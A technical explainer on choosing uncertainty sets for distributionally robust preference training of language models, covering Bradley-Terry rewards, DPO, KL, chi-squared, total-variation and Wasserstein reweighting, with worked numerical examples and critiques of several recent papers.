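# Choosing the uncertainty set when alignment training optimizes for the worst case

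## Preference training and the worst-case objective

Preference training is the stage of language-model development in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. A person or another AI model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes responses like the winner more probable. Most methods minimize the average error over the comparisons that the developers collected. Robust methods optimize for the worst case instead. The developers specify a family of data distributions, user groups or reward functions, called an uncertainty set (or "ambiguity set"), and train the model to do as well as it can on whichever member it performs worst on. Two teams with the same data and starting model can end up with quite different models because they chose different sets.

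*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists preference training alongside two other methods in current use: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training handles the rest, mostly style, tone and small judgments of quality that nobody can write down as a rule.

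### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference training famous. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect comparisons of its responses, and train a second model to predict which responses people like. They then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the comparison step in 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used roughly a million preference pairs.

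To turn a pile of comparisons into a number that training can maximize, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

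where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip. A gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward: add 10 to every response to a prompt and the predicted choices stay the same.

The reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model modified to output a single number. Developers train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response that won each comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost.

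Next comes the model itself. In this literature it goes by the name of policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy should earn high reward without wandering far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the instruction-tuned model from the start of the process. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

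where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The exact solution is known. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

This can nearly erase labelers' disagreement from the model's behavior on a prompt. Suppose that 80% of labelers prefer response 1 to response 2, and 20% prefer the reverse. The best-fitting reward gap is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of response 1 over response 2 by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Bradley-Terry fits a single reward function, so it can only treat the minority's preference as noise around the majority's. Lambert lists as an open question whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal.

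The learned reward is also only an estimate, and training relies heavily on it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it a proxy for what people want and cite a 2023 experiment by Gao and co-authors. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model, used to represent real quality, rose and then fell. This happens partly because optimization changes which responses the policy produces, so the reward model ends up scoring kinds of responses that were rare in its training comparisons.

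Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, runs the exact solution above backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,s(x,y) + C(x), \qquad s(x,y) = \ln\pi(y\mid x) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference to the policy, and $C(x)$ comes from a sum over every possible response, far too large to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and $C(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the quantity that Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, call the DPO margin:

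$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big], \qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m_\theta).$$

$\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters, and $s_\theta$ is the change $s$ for the policy with those parameters. The margin measures how much more the policy has raised the winner than the loser, relative to the reference. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.13 for a comparison the policy has learned well, with a margin of 2, and 2.13 for one it orders incorrectly, with a margin of −2.

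These losses matter later because an adversary looks for large ones. In DPO's gradient, each comparison is multiplied by a factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is larger for a badly ordered pair (0.88 at a margin of −2) than for a well-learned one (0.12 at a margin of 2). This factor speeds up the learning of hard pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without it. But it does not change each comparison's weight in the objective, which is still $1/n$. Lambert lists this equal weighting among DPO's weaknesses, and many robust methods change it.

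DPO usually performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, according to Lambert, but it is still widely used because it is simple and takes little compute. It is also convenient for robustness theory because its objective is a plain average over a fixed dataset.

### The average and the worst case

Write $\xi$ for one comparison and $\ell(\theta;\xi)$ for its loss. Ordinary training solves

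$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;\xi_i).$$

This objective is sound if future users resemble the people who produced the data, but they may not. Lambert notes that professional workforces label the data for the most popular models, and outsiders know little about who these labelers are or whether they follow their own values or the customer's instructions. The proportions in a preference dataset reflect which labelers were available, which prompts they labeled, and the contract they worked under.

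Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average with a maximum over distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;\xi)].$$

In most applications, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is a ball containing every distribution $Q$ within some radius $\rho$ of a nominal distribution, usually the training data. If the uncertain object is a reward function, the signs flip and the policy maximizes the smallest reward that any function in the set assigns.

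Researchers call the inner maximization "the adversary", though it need not correspond to a hostile person. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call it "nature's subproblem". The developer commits to $\theta$ first, and the adversary then picks the worst $Q$ for that $\theta$. In practice, training alternates between the two steps, and the worst distribution changes as the model improves.

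*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two fields by whether the data distribution changes before or after the decision. DRO prepares for a change after the decision, such as a new population of users, while robust statistics corrects for one that came before it, such as corrupted records. A statistician who knows that the records contain errors can be optimistic and look for the plausible clean dataset on which the loss is smallest, which is a min-min problem instead of a min-max one. Preference data have both problems, and the remedies conflict. If a comparison with a large loss comes from an under-represented user, a min-max objective is right to emphasize it, but if the labeler clicked the wrong button, the same objective amplifies a mistake. The loss alone cannot distinguish these cases, and whether a robust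 method helps depends a good deal on which of them is more common in the data.

### Where the worst-case objective came from

The idea predates modern machine learning. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed only the mean and variance of demand and looked for the order that does best under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Operations researchers at the time favored stochastic programming, which assumes that the planner knows the full distribution. In 1973, Allen Soyster dropped probabilities altogether and protected against every parameter value in a set. According to Kuhn and colleagues, that approach was often too cautious because it treated remote possibilities the same as likely ones. DRO falls between these two approaches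 because it uses probabilities without assuming they are known exactly.

Early uncertainty sets followed Scarf and fixed a few moments, such as means and variances. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets included implausible distributions that no amount of data could rule out. Work from 2013 onward replaced them with balls centered on the observed data distribution. The radius of a ball can shrink as more data accumulates. Almost all robust preference training uses uncertainty sets of this kind.

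Machine learning was already using DRO under other names. Blanchet and colleagues review proofs that ridge regression, the LASSO, AdaBoost and dropout each solve a worst-case problem for some choice of set. Some robust objectives are therefore equivalent to familiar penalties, and a new derivation does not guarantee a new model. Fairness became a concern when researchers built the set from groups of people, so that the worst case was the worst-served group. In 2020, Sagawa and co-authors introduced Group DRO, which takes the maximum loss over mixtures of labeled groups. Ramesh and co-authors applied it to preference training in 2024 as Group Robust Preference Optimization.

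Another defense of the worst-case criterion comes from psychology. In Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, many people preferred betting on an urn with known proportions of colored balls to betting on one with unknown proportions. Kuhn and colleagues cite this aversion to ambiguity in support of the criterion. It is weak support for training a language model that way. People's dislike of unknown odds explains why the criterion appeals to them, but a developer choosing for millions of users needs a reason to give up some average performance for a better worst case, and a basis for deciding how much.

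### Four choices

A robust method is only as specific as its uncertainty set, so readers learn very little from the claim "we optimize for the worst case" until the developer has settled four things.

Methods differ first in what they let the adversary change. Jian and Yang split the distribution of a comparison into four parts: which group the user belongs to, which prompt arrives, which two responses appear, and which of them the user prefers. Their method lets the adversary change the groups, prompts and preferences, each within its own limit, but not the response pairs, because the dataset has already fixed them. Other methods allow less. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) fixes the prompt and the list of candidate responses and lets only the ranking change, which suits a developer who worries about careless annotators but not about new users. Wang and colleagues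 keep the comparisons fixed and let the adversary change the rewards.

The designer must also choose how to measure the distance between distributions. Divergences such as KL compare two distributions point by point, whereas transport distances measure how hard it is to move probability from one place to another, using a cost function that the designer sets. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Suppose that a preference dataset contains no questions about tenancy law. An adversary limited by KL divergence can only reweight the examples that exist, so tenancy law keeps a weight of zero at any radius. With a transport distance, probability can move from a question about employment contracts to one about leases if the cost function defines the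 two as close. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the general point that the shape of the set, and not only its radius, determines which shifts a model is protected against. Enlarging a set of the wrong shape makes the model more cautious without protecting it against the shifts that the set leaves out.

The third choice is the radius of the uncertainty set. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the nominal distribution and the method reduces to ordinary training. Radii measured with different distances are not comparable, and the mathematics does not determine which value is right for a given product.

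Finally, the developer chooses whether to score value or regret. Most methods score value, which is the loss or reward itself. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. One argument for regret is that comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model leave the absolute level of reward undetermined, and the gap between two policies' rewards does not depend on that level.

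### One dataset, three models

In a hypothetical example, a company gets 80% of its preference comparisons from user group A and 20% from group B. Training could produce any of three policies, each of which serves the two groups unequally, as scored on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary may raise group B's share to at most $w$ but does not change either group's preferences.

| | Group A | Group B | Average (B at 20%) | Worst case, $w = 0.5$ | Worst case, $w = 1$ |
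|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | **0.65** | 0.60 |
| Policy 3 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.618 | 0.615 | **0.61** |

Ordinary training picks policy 1. Group B does worse than group A under all three policies, so the adversary always raises B's share to the limit $w$, and the worst-case utilities of policies 1, 2 and 3 are $0.90-0.70w$, $0.70-0.10w$ and $0.62-0.01w$. Policy 1 has the highest worst-case utility until $w$ reaches 1/3, policy 2 from there to about 0.89, and policy 3 beyond that. The comparisons and labels are the same throughout, so the choice of uncertainty set determines which model the company trains.

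The same limits can be stated as radii. Jian and Yang measure shifts in group proportions by total variation distance, which for two groups equals the change in B's share. Policy 1 therefore remains the choice at any radius below 0.13, and policy 3 becomes the choice at about 0.69. In KL divergence from the nominal distribution, the same two thresholds are about 0.05 and 1.11. A developer who kept a radius of 0.1 when switching between the two distances would unintentionally change which model is chosen.

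The last switch, from policy 2 to policy 3, is hard to defend on these numbers because group B gains only 0.01, while group A loses 0.08 and the average user loses 0.062. Scoring policies by regret would avoid this switch, because policy 2 has the smallest worst-case regret of the three even at $w=1$.

In this table, the company could get the same result by rebalancing its data, since fixing B's share at $w$ gives the same answer as letting the adversary choose any share up to $w$. This equivalence no longer holds once some policy favors group B. Suppose we add a fourth policy with utilities of 0.30 for A and 0.85 for B. If the company resamples its data so that B supplies 70%, the fourth policy has the best average, at 0.685, but group A gets only 0.30. A min-max objective with $w = 0.7$ still chooses policy 2, because the adversary can leave B's share at 20%, where the fourth policy's average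 is only 0.41.

Real training runs seldom present such a stark choice. Lambert considers the choice among DPO-like algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data, and training with a robust objective can only produce policies that those two make reachable. If every reachable policy serves both groups about equally well, or if one policy is best for both, the company will get much the same model whichever uncertainty set it chooses.

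## Reweighting the training examples

The simplest adversary can only change how much each of the developers' collected comparisons counts. It cannot write new prompts or reverse labels. It replaces the usual weight of $1/n$ on each comparison with nonnegative weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that sum to one, chosen to maximize $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the model's current loss on comparison $i$. Without a limit, it would put all the weight on the comparison with the highest loss. A divergence ball limits how far the weights can move from $1/n$.

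### Four limits on the weights

Total variation distance, $\frac12\sum_i|q_i-\frac1n|$, is the amount of weight moved between comparisons. An adversary with radius $\rho$ moves a weight of $\rho$ to the comparison with the largest loss. It takes this weight from the comparisons with the smallest losses, starting with the smallest and reducing each one's weight to zero before taking from the next. The other comparisons keep their weight of $1/n$.

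CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It corresponds to a cap: no comparison may weigh more than $1/(\alpha n)$. The adversary fills the worst comparisons to the cap until the weight runs out. An equivalent formula replaces the search over weights with a search for one threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i-t,\,0)\Big\}.$$

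The best $t$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction from the rest, and comparisons with losses below it contribute nothing to the gradient. The total variation adversary has a similar formula, in which the worst-case loss is $\rho$ times the largest loss plus $1-\rho$ times the CVaR at level $1-\rho$.

The chi-squared divergence, $\frac1n\sum_i(nq_i-1)^2$, averages the squared relative changes in weight, so one large change costs more than many small ones. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in front, which halves the radius of the same ball.) Write $\bar\ell$ for the mean loss and $s$ for its standard deviation. The relative changes $nq_i-1$ average to zero, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

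$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\frac1n\sum_i(nq_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho}\,s.$$

The adversary reaches this bound by making each change proportional to the loss's distance from the mean:

$$q_i=\frac1n\Big(1+\sqrt\rho\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\Big).$$

The formula holds as long as no weight is negative. In a larger ball, the adversary sets the weights of the best-learned comparisons to zero and gains less than the bound allows.

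For the KL divergence, $\sum_i q_i\ln(nq_i)$, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the limit $\rho$ and a multiplier $\mu$ to the requirement that the weights sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i-\lambda(\ln(nq_i)+1)-\mu=0$. The logarithm of each weight therefore rises in a straight line with the loss, and

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

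The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a temperature: a lower one concentrates the weights on the largest losses. These weights satisfy $\ln(nq_i)=\ell_i/\lambda-\ln\big(\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}\big)$. When we substitute this into $\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\lambda\sum_i q_i\ln(nq_i)$, the losses cancel and only $\lambda\ln\big(\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}\big)$ remains. Adding back $\lambda\rho$ and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives the dual:

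$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}\le\rho}\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The two sides are equal because the objective is linear in the weights and the ball is convex, with the nominal weights strictly inside it. This reduces a search over $n$ weights to a search over one number, the temperature $\lambda$. The second term is the log-mean-exp of the losses, a soft maximum that approaches the mean when $\lambda$ is high and the largest loss when $\lambda$ is low. Once $\rho$ reaches $\ln n$, the adversary can put all the weight on one comparison, and the best $\lambda$ falls to zero.

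Take three comparisons with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0:

| Set | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 2.0 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 1.08 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| KL, temperature 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| CVaR, worst third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

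We can also use the KL row to check the dual. The divergence of its weights from equal weights is 0.315, and the log-mean-exp of the losses is 1.23. Their sum is 1.54.

The sets also differ in which shifts they make cheap. Suppose the adversary wants to raise the share of one kind of prompt:

| Change in share | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
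| 0.1% to 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 9.8 |

The total variation distance is the same for both shifts. The chi-squared divergence is about 245 times as large for the second, so a chi-squared ball of ordinary size protects against changes in the common uses of a model but hardly at all against a surge in a rare one.

### KLDPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the KL weights to DPO and called the method KLDPO. Each training step has four parts:

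1. Compute the DPO loss of every comparison in the batch under the current policy.
2. Collect these losses from all the machines that share the batch and take their mean. A single machine may hold only a few comparisons, too few for stable weights.
3. Give each comparison a weight proportional to $\exp((\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a fixed temperature.
4. Add up the weighted losses and take a gradient step.

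Subtracting the mean multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it makes no difference once the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

In DPO, $e^{\ell}$ equals $1/\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. At temperature 1, a comparison's weight is therefore inversely proportional to the probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the labeler's choice. A pair with a margin of −2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2. DPO's gradient factor is already 7.4 times as large for the first pair, so under KLDPO the combined ratio is about 55 to 1.

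The theory fixes a radius and solves for the temperature, whereas KLDPO fixes the temperature and lets the radius vary. All DPO losses start out equal, so KLDPO begins as plain DPO. If the three losses in the example shrank to a tenth of their size, temperature 1 would give weights of 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37, while a fixed radius of 0.315 would still give 0.12, 0.16 and 0.72. With a fixed temperature, the weights therefore become more even when the model fits all the data about equally well, while a fixed radius keeps them uneven even if the remaining differences in loss are small. Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1 for their Llama models. At 0.005, an example whose loss is only 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, so KLDPO can still weight examples very unevenly when their losses are nearly equal.

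KLDPO has a weaker statistical guarantee than DPO. For a simplified class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in KLDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. At those rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for KLDPO and four times as much for DPO. These are upper bounds on the error, and whether a better analysis would close the gap is an open question. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, KLDPO held up better than DPO when the test preferences differed from the training preferences.

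### Total variation at every stage of RLHF

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used total variation balls as the uncertainty set in reward modeling, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. At each step, their method draws a minibatch, finds the worst-case weights for its examples, and reweights the gradient accordingly. In PPO, these weights emphasize prompts on which the policy currently earns little reward after the KL penalty.

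The paper trains reward models from Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 400,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model ranks pairs of responses correctly. Average accuracy over five runs was 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, a difference about as large as the standard errors. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. At a radius of 0.4 the average dropped to 61.0%, and at 1.0 to 46.4%, which is worse than guessing. The paper also reports a gain of 23.4 points on one subset of the reasoning tasks, but this comes from a single atypical run at a radius of 0.4, where reasoning accuracy averaged only 52.1% over five runs.

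The shape of the ball probably explains the collapse. A total variation adversary puts all the weight it moves on the worst pair in the minibatch, which may well be mislabeled. That pair contributes more than 40% of every gradient at a radius of 0.4 and the whole gradient at 1.0.

DPO only partly fits this explanation. Its score on held-out data from the training source rose steadily with the radius, from 60.9 to 64.5 at a radius of 1.0. On two other test sets, its score peaked at a smaller radius. The MT-Bench score rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at a radius of 0.4. The HHH-Alignment score rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at 0.8, then fell to 64.5 at 1.0. PPO's gains were smaller and showed no steady trend. Mandal and colleagues do not explain why DPO tolerates radii that severely degrade a reward model.

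Their convergence proofs for reward modeling and DPO have a gap. The worst case within a minibatch understates the worst case over the whole dataset, and the proofs rely on a lemma that this shortfall shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for minibatches of size $n$. Suppose that one comparison in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. Over the full dataset, an adversary with a radius of 0.2 reaches a loss of 0.2. A minibatch of 10,000 almost never contains the bad comparison, so the adversary usually reaches 0. The lemma would limit the shortfall to about 0.15, but it is nearly 0.2. As minibatches grow, the lemma's limit shrinks much faster than the chance of including the bad comparison rises. The lemma's proof bounds one norm of the weights by another, with the inequality reversed. The experiments do not depend on the lemma, but the method as run protects against the worst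 comparison in each minibatch, so its adversary is milder than the one in the objective.

### Small balls and the variance of the loss

The chi-squared bound derived above, $\bar\ell+\sqrt\rho\,s$, is the average loss plus a penalty on how unevenly the model performs. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, proved that for bounded losses and small balls, the worst-case loss equals this expression with high probability, provided that the losses vary enough. When the loss is convex, the worst-case loss is also convex, which makes it easier to minimize than a variance penalty, which can have several local minima. Neural networks don't get this advantage because their losses are not convex, but a developer can still use the equality to understand what a small chi-squared ball does.

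Duchi and Namkoong wanted to protect against sampling error, not a change in users, so their radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 10,000 examples and a typical confidence level, the penalty would be about 0.02 standard deviations. A fixed radius of 0.1 adds 0.32 standard deviations regardless of the amount of data. In their classification experiments, the robust objective improved accuracy on rare classes but slightly reduced it on common ones.

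The same approximation relates KL radii to chi-squared radii. For small changes in weight, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so a KL ball of radius 0.01 is nearly the same set as a chi-squared ball of radius 0.02.

When the penalty replaces the ball, the gradient of $\bar\ell+\sqrt\rho\,s$ weights each example by exactly the chi-squared formula, even where that formula gives a negative weight. Training then increases the loss on the examples with negative weights, which are the ones the model handles best. At a radius of 0.1, this affects only examples whose loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations below the mean.

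### Reweighting parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) reweights passages within the model's own responses. A long solution to a math problem is mostly routine, with a few points where the model commits to an approach. A single weight for the whole response cannot weight those points differently from the routine passages.

The method builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a version of PPO that uses a DPO-trained model to reward every token. The method splits each response into spans at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, with at least 16 tokens per span and at most eight spans per response. A span's loss is the average PPO loss of its tokens. The nominal distribution weights all responses equally and divides each response's weight equally among its spans, so long responses do not dominate. The adversary then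 reweights all the spans in a batch of 256 responses, within either a KL ball of radius 0.01 or a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1. The chi-squared version uses the penalty formula.

High loss means something different in PPO than in DPO. At the start of an update, a token's PPO loss is the negative of its advantage, an estimate of how much better that token turned out than the policy's usual choice. The adversary therefore gives more weight to spans that went worse than expected, and more of each update goes toward discouraging them.

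Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 math problems and measured accuracy in percent:

| | RTO | Chi-squared, whole responses | Chi-squared, spans | KL, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 73.2 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 18.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.3 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

Most of the gain on GSM8K appears without any spans, while nearly all of the gain on MATH-500 depends on them. Each figure comes from one training run, and a 4.4-point difference on MATH-500 is 22 problems. The runs also differ in their KL coefficient, which was 0.01 for the RTO baseline and 0.005 for the robust versions. The lower coefficient lets the policy move further from its starting point, which may explain some of the improvement over RTO. The chi-squared version's lead over the KL version is equally hard to interpret,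 because the chi-squared ball is about five times as large by the conversion above.

In coding tests with Qwen3-8B, RTO scored 60.6% on the MBPP benchmark, and the robust versions scored 69.0% and 70.2%. Plain supervised fine-tuning scored 69.4%, so the robust objective mainly recovered the accuracy that RTO had lost. The robust versions took only 16–17% longer to train, and their accuracy stayed within half a point of RTO's 80.2% on test problems from the same source as the training problems.

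### The worst prompts or the worst responses

"The worst 10%" can refer to prompts or to responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR in RLHF, defining it as the average of the returns at or below a chosen quantile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that calculates CVaR separately for each prompt, over the policy's possible responses. CVaR over prompts first averages the returns for each prompt's responses, then selects the prompts with the worst averages.

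Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 on half its responses to prompt A and 0 on the other half, and always earns 0.4 on prompt B. CVaR over the worst half of prompts selects B, because its average reward is 0.4 and A's is 0.5. CVaR over the worst half of each prompt's responses is 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so A is worse by that measure. A developer worried about neglected topics needs CVaR over prompts, and one worried about occasional terrible answers needs CVaR over responses.

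Reweighting prompts also has less effect than it may seem to. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) notes that in preference training, a risk measure over prompts leaves the optimal policy for each prompt unchanged and affects only the course of training. Each prompt has its own best distribution over responses, which stays the same when the prompt is given more weight. The weights matter when prompts compete for the same parameters, or when training stops before the model fits them all.

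When labelers disagree about the same prompt, reweighting individual comparisons can move the optimum toward indifference between the responses. In the earlier example, an 80% majority for response 1 multiplied that response's odds by about a million. A total variation adversary with a radius of 0.1 raises the minority's share to 30%. The best-fitting reward gap then falls from $\ln 4$ to $\ln(7/3)$, and the odds are multiplied by only about 4,800. At a radius of 0.3 or more, the best gap is zero and the policy keeps its original odds.

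### What reweighting cannot reach

Chi-squared balls, like KL balls in the tenancy-law example, cannot put weight on examples missing from the data, because both divergences become infinite if they do. CVaR can't either, because it caps each weight at a multiple of the nominal weight, which is zero for a missing example. Total variation would in theory let the adversary move a share $\rho$ of the weight onto a comparison that nobody collected. But DPO's loss has no upper limit, so an adversary free to invent comparisons could make the worst case arbitrarily bad, and Mandal and colleagues restrict theirs to the minibatch.

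The restriction applies to preferences as well as prompts. If every labeler in the dataset preferred short answers, no choice of weights produces a population that prefers long ones. Xu and colleagues motivate KLDPO with the example of a model trained mostly on one group's preferences and then used by a group with different ones. A KL ball covers that case only if the data include some of the second group's comparisons. Their proof also assumes good coverage, meaning that the data vary enough in every relevant direction under every distribution in the ball. Mandal and colleagues' tests on other datasets suggest that a reweighted model may still do better on unfamiliar prompts, but any such gain comes from how the network generalizes, and the worst-case objective does not guarantee it.

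Adding a few comparisons from a missing group is enough to bring the group into the uncertainty set, but training then depends heavily on them. Ten comparisons make up 0.1% of a dataset of 10,000. If an adversary raises their share to 10%, each one gets a hundred times its ordinary weight, so a careless label among them counts as much as a hundred ordinary comparisons.

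## Moving the training examples

A Wasserstein ball limits the adversary by transport distance. The adversary can therefore turn the collected comparisons into ones that nobody collected, as in the tenancy-law example. For text, the hardest part of the design is deciding how much distance to assign to each change.

### The price of a move

Let $d(z,z')$ be the distance between comparisons $z$ and $z'$. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much probability goes from each example in the nominal distribution $P$ to each example in the new distribution $Q$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

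$$W_p(Q,P)=\Big(\min_\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The order $p$ determines how much weight the Wasserstein distance gives to long moves. Moving every example by 0.1 produces a distance of at most 0.1 at any order. Moving a tenth of the examples by 1 produces a distance of up to 0.1 at $p=1$ but up to 0.32 at $p=2$, so a higher order favors many small moves over a few large ones. At $p=\infty$ only the longest move counts, and the adversary can move every example by up to the radius.

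Searching over all distributions in the ball is impossible, but a multiplier helps here as it did for KL. Charge the adversary a price $\lambda$ per unit of $d^p$. Any distribution in the ball uses at most $\rho^p$ units, so its expected loss is at most $\lambda\rho^p$ plus the best the adversary could do if it paid for every move. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state the conditions under which the best price turns this bound into an equality:

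$$\max_{W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary can now treat each example separately, moving it to wherever the loss minus the penalty for moving it is largest. This mainly requires that the loss grow no faster than $d^p$ at long distances. Otherwise the adversary could move a small amount of probability far away and make the worst-case loss infinite.

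### From a small ball to a gradient penalty

When the radius is small, the inner problem has a simple approximate solution. Take $p=2$ and ordinary Euclidean distance, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the example $z_i$. (Training normally uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which is a different quantity.) A short move $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g_i\cdot\delta$ and costs $\lambda\|\delta\|^2$. The best move is $\delta=g_i/2\lambda$, which gains $\|g_i\|^2/4\lambda$ after the fee. Let $G$ be the root mean square of the gradient lengths. The dual then asks for the price that minimizes $\lambda\rho^2+G^2/4\lambda$. That price is $G/2\rho$, and the worst-case loss becomes

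$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+\rho\,G,\qquad G=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}.$$

Suppose three examples have gradient lengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, and the radius is 0.1. At $p=2$ the adversary moves them by 0.008, 0.042 and 0.168, and the penalty is 0.12. At $p=\infty$ it moves all three by 0.1, and the penalty falls to 0.09. At $p=1$ it moves only the steepest example, and the penalty is 0.20. A Wasserstein ball penalizes a loss that changes quickly with the input, unlike a chi-squared ball, which penalizes uneven losses across the dataset.

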